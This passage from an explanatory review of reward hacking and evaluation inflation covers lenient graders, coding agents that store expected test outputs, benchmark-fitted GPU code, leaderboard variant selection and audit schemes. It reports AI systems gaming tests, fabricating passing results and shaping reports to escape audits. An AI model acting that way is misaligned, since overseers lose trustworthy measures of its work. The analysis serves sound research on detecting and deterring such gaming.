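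The two graders made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of more than 53,000 cases, the grader gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as a related concept or the right general topic. These proportions barely changed during training. The model seems to have produced more of the errors the grader already missed, rather than new kinds.

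Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without consulting the panel, when real improvement had stopped. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and then measured how much less probable those answers became when the model no longer had the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Under the weak grader, the training reward did not show when real improvement had stopped.

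A stronger grader can apply the rubric more accurately, but it cannot improve the rubric. To test whether the rubric was adequate, the researchers had the panel compare the original model with the medical model trained against the strong grader, both with and without the rubric. Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 questions. The trained model won 373 of these with the rubric and 77 without it. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model got worse.

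| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of their weight was on criteria for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 52% to 50%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. Adding material raised the score but reduced conciseness, which the rubrics did not measure. This would have happened even if the grader had applied the rubrics perfectly.

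The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric. When judging without the rubric, the panel also had instructions to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it probably increased the original model's lead. On HealthBench questions, the trained model lost more narrowly, winning 311 of 718 comparisons without a rubric. Training against the strong grader instead of the weak one still cut the fall in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science.

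### Features that don't work together

Large programs have the same problem, because developers often test features one at a time. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to build from scratch, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which covered a single feature. Hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification required. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test might need all three in one query.

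Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. It handled each feature separately, so its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to be larger for longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a weak predictor of the gap for any particular project.

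Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, because a program that meets the specification should pass both sets of tests. This seems too broad, since an agent that can't make features work together will produce the same gap without exploiting anything. Their inspection found few deliberate exploits. In the most striking one, an agent asked to build a C compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. Its program scored 97% on those tests and zero on the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a genuine compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the fake because its visible score was higher.

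Adding visible tests that combined features helped to separate missing ability from missing incentive. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that agents could have done the work but had no incentive to. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. More tests can't give an agent an ability it lacks, but they may show that the ability is missing before the program goes into use.

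Human supervision does not remove the problem if the tests all omit the same kind of case. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human guidance with a standard suite of over 900 valid programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, and the standard suite contains no invalid programs. The gap of 14.5 points compares with a typical gap of 55 points for unsupervised agents on this task.

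In an earlier study, the same team had models speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do most of the computing when a model trains. The models could measure each kernel's speed in isolation. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel became faster but the full training job did not. Speeding up a kernel that takes little of the job's total time barely affects the job, so this result doesn't always indicate a trick.

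### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Answer checkers in mathematics also check only part of the work, because they ignore the reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce correct final answers, then gave it up to 1,024 tries at each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. The model found the correct answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but with sound reasoning on only 26.7%. The reasoning was judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed well with human experts. Over so many tries, however, even rare grading mistakes could make a problem look solved, so 26.7% may still be too high.

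Some flawed solutions assumed a condition that happened to hold, or tested a few cases and declared a general rule. Others contained what Mang and colleagues call miracle steps, where the right result appeared after reasoning that did not lead to it. When they made the model answer these problems without working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely replies 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems whose solutions had other kinds of flaws. The model may have recalled answers it had seen before, although the experiment does not prove this.

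Stronger models made such mistakes less often. On 32 problems chosen because the small model had solved them only by unsound reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers relied on unsound reasoning, compared with 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates would be lower on ordinary problems. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check the work of older Llama and Qwen models, and found that generating more solutions and choosing among them did not remove the flaws. Scores that count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds were the most inflated.

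Rewarding only the answer may still improve reasoning, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Checking the final answer is then a noisy test of the steps, with a positive Youden's index. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that this kind of training encourages correct reasoning on the training problems, but offers no guarantee for other problems. This is compatible with Mang and colleagues' results, because a model can reason better than before and still get many right answers through bad reasoning.

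The written steps may also have little effect on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports tasks on which cutting a trained model's reasoning short barely changed its answers. The model could often solve these tasks without writing any steps, so training could raise its accuracy without affecting the steps it wrote.

Mang and colleagues then replaced the answer check with a learned grader that scored the whole solution against a rubric for each problem. The share of problems solved with sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were longer. After this training, the answer-only score was still 21 points too high. Gemini had also written the rubrics and scored the examples used to train the new grader,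 so the model may have learned to produce solutions that Gemini scores highly, though a human check found no sign of this.

Grading only the steps is also partial. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a Qwen model with half a billion parameters produced valid reasoning on 40% of 45 test questions after training on answers alone, and on 22% after training on steps alone. Step-only training often led to long solutions that were plausible line by line but contradicted themselves. A reward with 90% of its weight on steps and 10% on the answer raised the share of valid reasoning to 60%. For proofs, which have no final answer to compare, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to grade the whole argument. That grader sometimes reported faults that were not there, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a further check on the faults it reports.

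## Choosing which attempts are graded or reported

A grader that is right on average can still produce an inflated score if someone decides which results count after seeing them. A developer may publish the best of several versions of a model, leave out failed runs, or keep adjusting a system until it does well on one fixed test. An automatic search selects results in a similar way whenever it keeps the highest-scoring candidate.

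### The best of many variants

Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on its own random sample of 500 tasks. Chance gives each score a standard error of about 2.2 points. The highest of the 27 scores is expected to be about two standard errors above the true value, or about 54.5%. The highest score therefore overstates the true success rate on average, even though each score is an unbiased estimate on its own.

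Reporting the best score among several versions inflates the result even without grading errors, unlike retrying a task until a lenient grader accepts an answer. The expected excess grows slowly with the number of versions, from 0.6 standard errors for two to 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred. A longer test reduces the excess because it has a smaller standard error. Giving every version the same tasks also reduces it, because an unusually easy set then helps them all equally and only the remaining luck affects which version is chosen.

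If the versions really differ, part of the top scorer's lead will be real. Testing that version again on fresh tasks gives an unbiased score.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each opponent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from two million of these contests and found that some developers privately tested several unreleased variants and published the rating of only one. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

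The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

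A rough calculation supports the lower figure if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 27 ratings would be about 13 points too high. A model with a 13-point lead would win about 52% of votes.

Arena also points out that votes keep arriving after the developer has made its choice, and that selection does not bias these later votes. If a rating is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 9,000 would reduce the excess to about 3 points. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the rating provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. In this example, the rating would still be about 6.6 points too high when Arena removed the label.

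To test the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objects that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can submit twice and publish only the higher rating still benefits from the noise.

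Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that difference is probably real, so private testing can raise a developer's score by more than the 11 points expected from luck alone. Arena thinks it is good for developers to find their best models this way, which seems reasonable if every developer has the same opportunity, but that is also in dispute. Arena says its published policy let any developer submit as many variants as the site could handle. Singh and colleagues say only a few developers seemed to know this. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Arena is defending its own policy and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

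The version that does best with Arena's voters may also differ from the one released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's operators as saying that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then added the public version to the site. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score, with no option to withdraw it, and limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time.

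### Runs left out of the total

Evaluators can also raise a score by excluding failures. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and passes 50, and the evaluator decides that 30 of the failed runs were due to faults and excludes them. The score rises from 50% to 50 out of 70, or 71%. The new figure is right only if the model would have passed the excluded tasks as often as the others. The true result could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, depending on how those 30 runs would have gone. If the evaluator can't repeat the excluded runs, it should report that range.

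How to score a missing result depends on why it is missing and what the test is for. A timeout is a failure if the time limit is part of the task, as it usually is for an agent that must finish within a budget. If the evaluator's server stalled, the evaluator should repeat the run because it doesn't measure the model's performance.

A refusal is a failure when the user needed the work done, but a pass when the model ought to refuse the task. In a test of dangerous abilities, counting refusals as failures could make a model look less capable than it is, so the evaluator should report them separately. If a grader crashes, the evaluator can grade the same output again. Dropping these outputs could inflate the score, because outputs that crash a grader may be unusually long or malformed, and therefore worse than average.

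Evaluators should decide what counts as a fault before they see the results, and they should check passing runs for faults too. Someone who investigates only failures will tend to find excuses for them. In the extreme case, where every failed task is excused and rerun once, a model with a 50% chance of passing each task would have an expected score of 75%.

Removing faulty tasks raises the same problem. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in about 82 of the problems that its model often failed. If a model passed 400 of the 500 problems but none of those 82, dropping the 82 would raise its score from 80% to 96%. The old score may have been too low, since some of the tests rejected working patches. But the new score would probably be too high, because nobody had searched the remaining problems as carefully for tests that accept wrong patches.

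### Many submissions to one test set

Repeated submissions to the same test are a problem even when every score is published and every failure is counted. On Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, competitors receive the test questions but not the answers. They submit their answers and see their score on a public leaderboard, which uses part of the test set. The final ranking uses the rest.

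Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* how a competitor can climb a public leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Suppose a competitor submits many lists of random answers to 4,000 yes-or-no questions. Each list scores close to 50%, but the competitor can keep the lists that score above 50% and combine them by majority vote, which adds up their small advantages. By a rough calculation, starting with 400 random lists would produce a combined list that scores about 57% on the leaderboard, compared with about 52% for the best single list. The competitor would still score about 50% on new questions.

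The gap between these two figures comes from using the feedback to build the next entry, which statisticians call adaptive analysis. If k submissions are fixed in advance and scored on n test questions, picking the best one produces an error that grows roughly as √(log k / n). An adaptive competitor can make the error grow much faster, as √(k/n). Anyone who keeps the changes that raised the score and drops the rest is using the same feedback, though few competitors would submit random answers.

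### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard that gives away much less information. Scores are error rates, so lower is better. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and publishes the error rate of the competitor's first entry, rounded to the nearest step.
2. When a new entry arrives, the organiser computes its error rate privately.
3. If the new rate is lower than the published one by more than a step, the organiser publishes it, again rounded.
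4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old figure.

For example, if the leaderboard shows an error rate of 30%, an entry with 29.4% leaves it at 30%, and an entry with 28.7% lowers it to 29%. With steps of one point, the figure can fall only about a hundred times, however many entries the competitor makes, so most submissions return a figure the competitor already had. Blum and Hardt show that there are few enough possible sequences of published figures for the test set to be reasonably accurate on every entry that could arise from them.

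With a suitable step size, the figure the Ladder publishes is provably very likely to be within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true error rate of the competitor's best entry so far, where k is the number of entries and n is the number of test questions. On a test of 4,000 questions, going from 10 entries to 1,000 can make the error on an ordinary leaderboard ten times as large, but it raises the limit on the Ladder's error by only 13%.

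That limit is loose, however. Ignoring constant factors, it is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 entries, while Blum and Hardt prove that no method can guarantee better than about √(log k / n), or 4 points on the same basis. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap with a randomised version whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4. In simulations of the random-answer attack, the original Ladder's error was far below its worst case and no larger than chance would produce.

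The main drawback is that competitors get less feedback. The score they see stays the same whether their entry improves by half a point or gets worse. Choosing the step size is also hard, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that automatically sets it to about one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best.

They replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition through this version, and the top ten changed only by a few swaps that were within the noise. That suggests the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. It doesn't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting in practice, because little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

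The guarantee also assumes that each competitor has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds.

### The reusable holdout

The Ladder tracks only a competitor's best result, but an analyst may want to check many different findings. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) developed a method for this called Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the hidden data, or holdout, only through a program. The program compares each finding's result on the training data with its result on the holdout. If the two are close, the program only confirms this, and otherwise it returns the holdout result with random noise added.

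Because a confirmation reveals very little about the holdout, the method remains valid for a number of questions that grows exponentially with the holdout's size, n, provided that the analyst's findings fail the check no more than roughly n² times. The drawbacks are the noise and this limit on failures, after which the analyst needs new data. The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a technique for preventing published results from depending much on any one person's record. Here it keeps the results from depending much on any one test item.

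Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Design* points out that neither method prevents a developer from specialising in the kind of question a test contains. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, training on a mixture with 70% Chatbot Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts similar to Chatbot Arena's, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. Arena objects that the gain might not carry over to the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a model as judge.

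### Why rankings survive better than scores

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested whether years of reuse had ruined the most popular test sets, as theory had led researchers to expect. It closely followed the original procedure to build new test sets for ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that drove much of the progress of the 2010s. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Newer models also did better on the new test sets, even though they had had more opportunity to adapt to the old one. The drop seems to come mostly from small differences between the old and new images. The study could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's original score by about the same amount, which would also make accuracy fall on the new test sets without changing the ranking.

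*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites similar results from Kaggle, where public rankings predicted rankings on the private data well. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who care only about clearly beating the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rules. Another, suggested by the title of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance.

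Textbooks forbid choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) on the test set, and developers are supposed to use separate validation data instead. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) compared the two methods by training 36,000 small models on five benchmarks, trying 30 settings at a time. Tuning on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, though often by less than other sources of chance variation. When every model was tuned this way, the rankings barely changed. Thirty settings is a modest search, so the result may not hold for much heavier tuning.

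Fregonara and colleagues stress that comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data is still unfair. A leaderboard is unfair in the same way when some developers test more private variants than others. If every developer picks the best of 27, all their scores rise by about two standard errors and the ranking is unbiased. If only one developer does, a rival with a single entry has to be about two standard errors better to have an even chance of ranking higher.

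Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and the reusable holdout, has since written a book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". His earlier essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, explains the phrase. Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but machine learning researchers put them online for everyone to use, and the field advanced anyway. He argues that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, because absolute scores do not carry over even between similar datasets. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot, a deliberately different collection of noisy web images, they ranked in the same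 order as on ImageNet.

Hardt doubts that rankings of language models will be as reliable. These models train on large parts of the internet, so one may have trained on far more material resembling the test than another. Many benchmarks also combine scores from many tasks, and adding a weak model to such a comparison can change the order of the top models. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) addresses the difference in training by proposing that every model get the same training on the task before being tested. This compares the models' potential, which may not be what a customer choosing a finished product wants to know.

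### Programs that fit the benchmark

When an automated search repeatedly selects programs by their scores on a small test, it can favor programs that do well only on that test. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up GPU programs for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model revised the current best program, and the search kept the revision if it scored higher on a few measured settings, such as particular input sizes. A wrong result in any of these settings reduced the whole score to zero, so a program could not raise its score by giving wrong results in settings where it was slow. Afterwards, Gallego tested each final program once on a setting that the search had not measured.

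The search produced programs at least 5% faster than the original in 53 cases, and in 16 of these (30%) the gain did not carry over to the new setting. Nine of the 16 programs were tuned only to the measured settings. Three relied on patterns in the measured data, and two gave wrong results in the new setting. The remaining two were genuine improvements, but their gains did not appear in the new setting because the hardware was already at its limit.

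In one cryptographic task, Opus's program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the measured settings but 10% slower than the original on the new setting. Opus had described its fast route as being for "the benchmark case". Another of its programs was 2.1 times as fast on the measured settings but ran at a third of the original's speed on the new setting. That program contained no visible special case, and Opus never mentioned the new setting in its reasoning.

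The 30% only approximates the rate of benchmark fitting, because it includes the two genuine improvements and leaves out four programs that passed because the task descriptions had revealed the supposedly hidden setting and the models had written code for it. Correcting for both gives 18 of 53, or 34%. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated the searches, the four special cases disappeared. In one of them, the speed on the hidden setting fell from 2.3 to 0.68 times the original.

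No one had asked the models to game the benchmark, and Gallego concludes that selection pressure alone was enough. That may be too strong. Selection explains why code that gamed the benchmark survived, but the models also received detailed results for each measured setting and sometimes knowingly wrote code for those settings. The rates are also uncertain, since Gallego ran each combination of model and task only once, on one type of chip. In three repeat runs, one genuine improvement reappeared, one program fitted the benchmark again in a different way, and one earlier gain did not recur.

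Gallego also calculates how many settings a search like this would need for its score to be trustworthy. Even if the model learned only whether each revision had beaten the previous best, the guaranteed margin of error after ten rounds on three settings would be wider than the score's entire range. With feedback that limited, guaranteeing the score to within a tenth of its range with 95% confidence would take about 530 settings. The detailed feedback the models actually received would raise that to about 67,000.

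A separate test on unseen settings takes far fewer resources, but it works only if the model can't guess those settings. Some cryptographic settings come from short public lists, and one model wrote code for a standard value it had not been told about. The test has to measure speed as well as correctness. Eight of the nine programs tuned to the measured settings gave correct results on the new setting but ran slower than the program they had replaced.

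## Random checks and the incentives they create

Testing on fresh cases can expose an inflated score after a search or training run ends, but developers would rather catch false passes during training, using the grades they already have. Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this, because a lenient grader's own record, however complete, can't show whether false passes exist or which passes are false. Developers therefore have to audit some outputs with a stricter grader. Their choice of outputs to audit and their response to the false passes they find both affect what the model learns.

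### What the grades leave open

The record in these proofs contains every prompt, answer and grade, along with anything a developer could compute from them, such as the model's parameters and gradients at each step. It lacks only independent evidence of which answers are right. For simplicity, the proofs assume that the grader never rejects a right answer.

Suppose a coding model could train against the same test suite in two possible worlds. In the first, every patch that passes is right. In the second, a third of the passing patches are wrong in ways the tests miss. If both runs start from the same model and use the same random numbers, then at every step the model writes the same patches, the tests give the same grades, and the training algorithm makes the same update. The two training records are therefore identical, and any alarm that depends only on the record goes off in both worlds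 or in neither. Its chance of detecting false passes equals its chance of a false alarm.

A monitor can know that some passes are false without knowing which ones. For any division of the passing patches into right and wrong, swapping the two labels gives a version that fits the record equally well and also contains false passes. A monitor that sees only the record gives each patch the same verdict in both versions, so every verdict is wrong in one of them.

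The same swap shows why the record can't safely be used to guide training. An update that makes false passes rarer under one set of labels makes right answers rarer under the other. So no rule based on the record alone can guarantee fewer false passes without a loss of right answers. That includes the usual penalty on KL divergence, which limits how far a model moves from its starting point. If the penalty holds the divergence to 0.02, the share of false passes can change by at most 10 percentage points, in either direction.

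These results rule out a guarantee that holds whatever the truth is, but they don't imply that every monitor fails on every task. A developer who knows from outside the record that a correct patch must work for all primes can reject one that works only for the primes in the tests. A monitor that looks for suspicious reasoning also relies on something outside the record, the assumption that such reasoning goes with wrong answers.

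### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers at random during training and used the results to push the model away from false passes. The simplest correction changes the parameters in the direction that reduces audited false passes fastest. This can also make right answers rarer, as it did at first in one simulation, because both kinds of answer depend on the same parameters. The researchers therefore removed the part of the correction that would change the pass rate. Every passing answer is either right or a false pass, so lowering the share of false passes without changing the pass rate must raise the share of right answers by the same amount.

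They tested this on the digit-replacement task described earlier, in which ordinary training ended with 99.4% of answers accepted but only 2.2% correct. With the correction, 97.2% of answers were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and only two points fewer, 95.2%, when they audited a quarter of them.

The digit task suited sparse audits, partly because the audits made no mistakes. The false passes also came from a single habit, copying a misleading hint, so each one an audit found was informative about the rest. In Zhang's experiment with leaky tests, the wrong programs shared no such habit, so auditing a quarter of them would probably have taught the model much less about the others.

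Low audit rates also add noise. If a developer audits a quarter of accepted answers, each false pass found has to count four times to represent those in the unaudited answers. At an audit rate of 1%, it would have to count 100 times, and a single unlucky batch could push the model in the wrong direction. Audits must also continue for as long as the lenient grader is in use. If the grader's rewards keep favouring false passes, the theory guarantees only that the share of false passes stays below a limit, which depends on how strong that pressure is relative to the correction.

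The guarantee doesn't hold for graders that also reject right answers. The model might stop producing the right answers they reject, so true success could fall even as false passes decline.

### How much checking makes cheating unprofitable

An audit can also carry a penalty, which changes what pays. In 1968, the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice that depends on the gain, the chance of capture and the punishment. The same reasoning gives a minimum audit rate. Suppose an unchecked cheat earns 1, a cheat that an audit catches loses F, and honest work earns h on average. If the developer audits a random share p of outputs and audits always catch cheating, a cheat earns on average

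(1 − p) − pF = 1 − p(1 + F).

This is less than h when

p > (1 − h)/(1 + F).

If honest work earns 0.6 and the only penalty for cheating is the loss of the reward, cheating has a lower expected reward than honest work once the audit rate exceeds 40%. Adding a fine of 3 lowers that threshold to 10%.

Hard tasks require more checking, because honest work earns less on them. If honest attempts succeed only 10% of the time, the threshold rises to 90% without a fine and 22.5% with a fine of 3. If an audit catches cheating only half the time, the developer needs to audit twice as often. On the hard task without a fine, that would mean a rate of 180%, so even auditing every attempt would not be enough.

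The condition matters even if a language model never makes this calculation. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a model as incentivised towards a behaviour only in the sense that the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. On that reading, the threshold is the audit rate above which the average update favours honest work over cheating. How closely training follows this average depends on how many audited outputs each update contains.

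Agarwal and colleagues also consider an auditor that is itself a model in training. Their condition for deterring the first model, which they call the solver, is the same as the one above in different notation. The auditor receives a reward for each cheat it catches, a penalty for each audit, and an extra penalty if the audited answer was honest. Suppose these amounts are 1, 0.1 and 0.2. If more than 75% of answers are honest, auditing lowers the auditor's reward on average, so it learns to audit less; if fewer are honest, it learns to audit more.

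In this game's only equilibrium, 75% of answers are honest and the audit rate is exactly at the deterrence threshold. Raising the fine from 0 to 3 lowers that audit rate from 40% to 10%, but the share of honest answers stays at 75% because it depends only on the auditor's rewards. Training doesn't generally settle at this equilibrium, since each model keeps reacting to changes in the other.

To address this, the researchers let a third program adjust both models' rewards during training. They tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, with one model writing programs and another checking them. The method reduced what they call coding hallucinations by as much as 52% compared with their best baselines, and by 32% on a separate benchmark compared with fixed pass-or-fail rewards. When they had trained the solver alone, it declined nearly every problem. If the auditor is a fixed program or a paid reviewer, a simpler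 remedy is for the developer to set the audit rate in advance and keep to it, though that means continuing to pay for audits that seldom find anything.

### Frequent mild checks or rare severe ones

According to the formula, rare audits with a large fine can deter as well as frequent audits with a small one. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding audits to one of the training set-ups described earlier, which used a small Qwen model and a small Qwen reward model. For some of the answers, an audit replaced the measured score with the true score, which came from the two larger reward models that defined true quality. If the measured score exceeded the true score by more than a set tolerance, the answer was also fined F times the excess. The tolerance was wide enough that 90% of the original model's answers would avoid the fine.

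The main comparison kept the audit rate multiplied by F at 1, so the expected fine for a given excess was the same at every audit rate. Because the audits brought true scores into training, the researchers measured success separately, by having two judging models from another family compare the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with the original model's. The table gives the trained model's win rate and the share of its measured gain that did not reflect better true quality.

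| Audits | Share of answers audited | F | Win rate | Unbacked share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| Random, true score only | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Random, rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Random, intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Random, frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Every answer, true score only | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

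Rare severe audits halved the unbacked share but barely improved the answers. On average, the win rate rose by 3.9 points for every tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5 points. Most of the rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and going from 5% to 20% added only half a point. Each figure comes from three runs.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise in training. The model wrote answers in groups of eight, and at a 2% audit rate only about 15% of these groups contain an audited answer, compared with 83% at a 20% rate. A severe fine, when one was imposed, could dominate the training update. The most extreme negative weight on an answer was −28.7 with rare audits, −7.5 with frequent ones and −1.3 with none. A model in training learns only from the fines it receives, whereas a person can take a large fine into account after only hearing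 about it.

More frequent audits also give the model more true scores to learn from, which could improve it even without deterrence. To separate the two effects, the researchers audited 5% of answers without fines. This raised the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points with fines, so most of the gain at that rate seems to come from the fines. The researchers did not repeat the comparison at a 20% audit rate, where the extra true scores would matter more.

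Two common alternatives did worse than using no audits. Penalising long answers lowered the win rate to 60.4%, and using the lower of two reward models' scores lowered it to 61.4%.

The targeted rule audited an answer when the Qwen reward model rated it much higher than a reward model from another family did. Wang and colleagues set the cut-off so that the rule would audit 5% of the original model's answers. As training changed the answers, such gaps became more common and the share audited rose to 8.2%. Per thousand audits, random checks at 5% raised the win rate by 0.28 points and targeted checks raised it by 0.26. The researchers describe the two as equally efficient. But the gain per audit fell quickly as random checks increased. Checking 20% of answers at random took 2.4 times as many audits as the targeted rule and gave a lower win rate. Targeting may therefore be better for a developer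 who can run more than a few audits, though the evidence is thin.

Another weakness of a fixed cut-off is that a model could learn to stay just below it. Economists call this bunching, and look for it in tax records by counting how many people report incomes just under a threshold. Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more answers just below the audit cut-off than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 points, so it could be due to chance. The share of answers audited went up, so the model did not escape the rule on a large scale.

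### Letting the answer decide what to check

A model can avoid checks more easily when they depend directly on what it says. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that report how much each part of a question influenced their answer. In a hiring question, for example, the parts might be the candidates' identities, their qualifications and the job's requirements. To check one part, a program replaces it several times and counts how often the answer changes. The model's penalty is the square of the difference between the reported and measured influence.

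If the program checked every part, or chose parts at random, this penalty would make honest reporting the best strategy. But checks take a lot of computation, and the obvious way to reduce it is to check mainly the parts that the model reports as important. A model can then avoid every check by reporting that no part has any influence. An honest report usually incurs some penalty, because a few replacements measure influence imprecisely. For example, if changing a part alters the answer half the time, three replacements can't give a result of exactly 50%, so an honest report of 50% loses 0.083 on average when the program checks it.

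Zhang and colleagues calculated the best reports for a purely self-interested agent, using influences measured on 4,000 examples. When the chance of a check was proportional to reported importance, the agent reported 63.1% of factors truthfully and 36.9% as having no influence. Adding a bonus for each checked factor that the agent had reported as important led it to exaggerate factors that had no effect. When checks were chosen without regard to the report, all its reports were truthful. Choosing just a tenth of the checks this way made about 98% of reports truthful, without adding any checks. Two other scoring formulas led to the same result.

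This random floor works because a false report is no longer a sure way to avoid checks. The floor's size has to depend on how noisy the checks are. If every factor changes the answer half the time and each check uses three replacements, then by the researchers' formulas, reporting no influence for any factor scores better than telling the truth unless the floor exceeds 25%. With nine replacements per check, 10% would be enough. The 10% floor worked in the researchers' data because this kind of noise was seldom large enough to matter.

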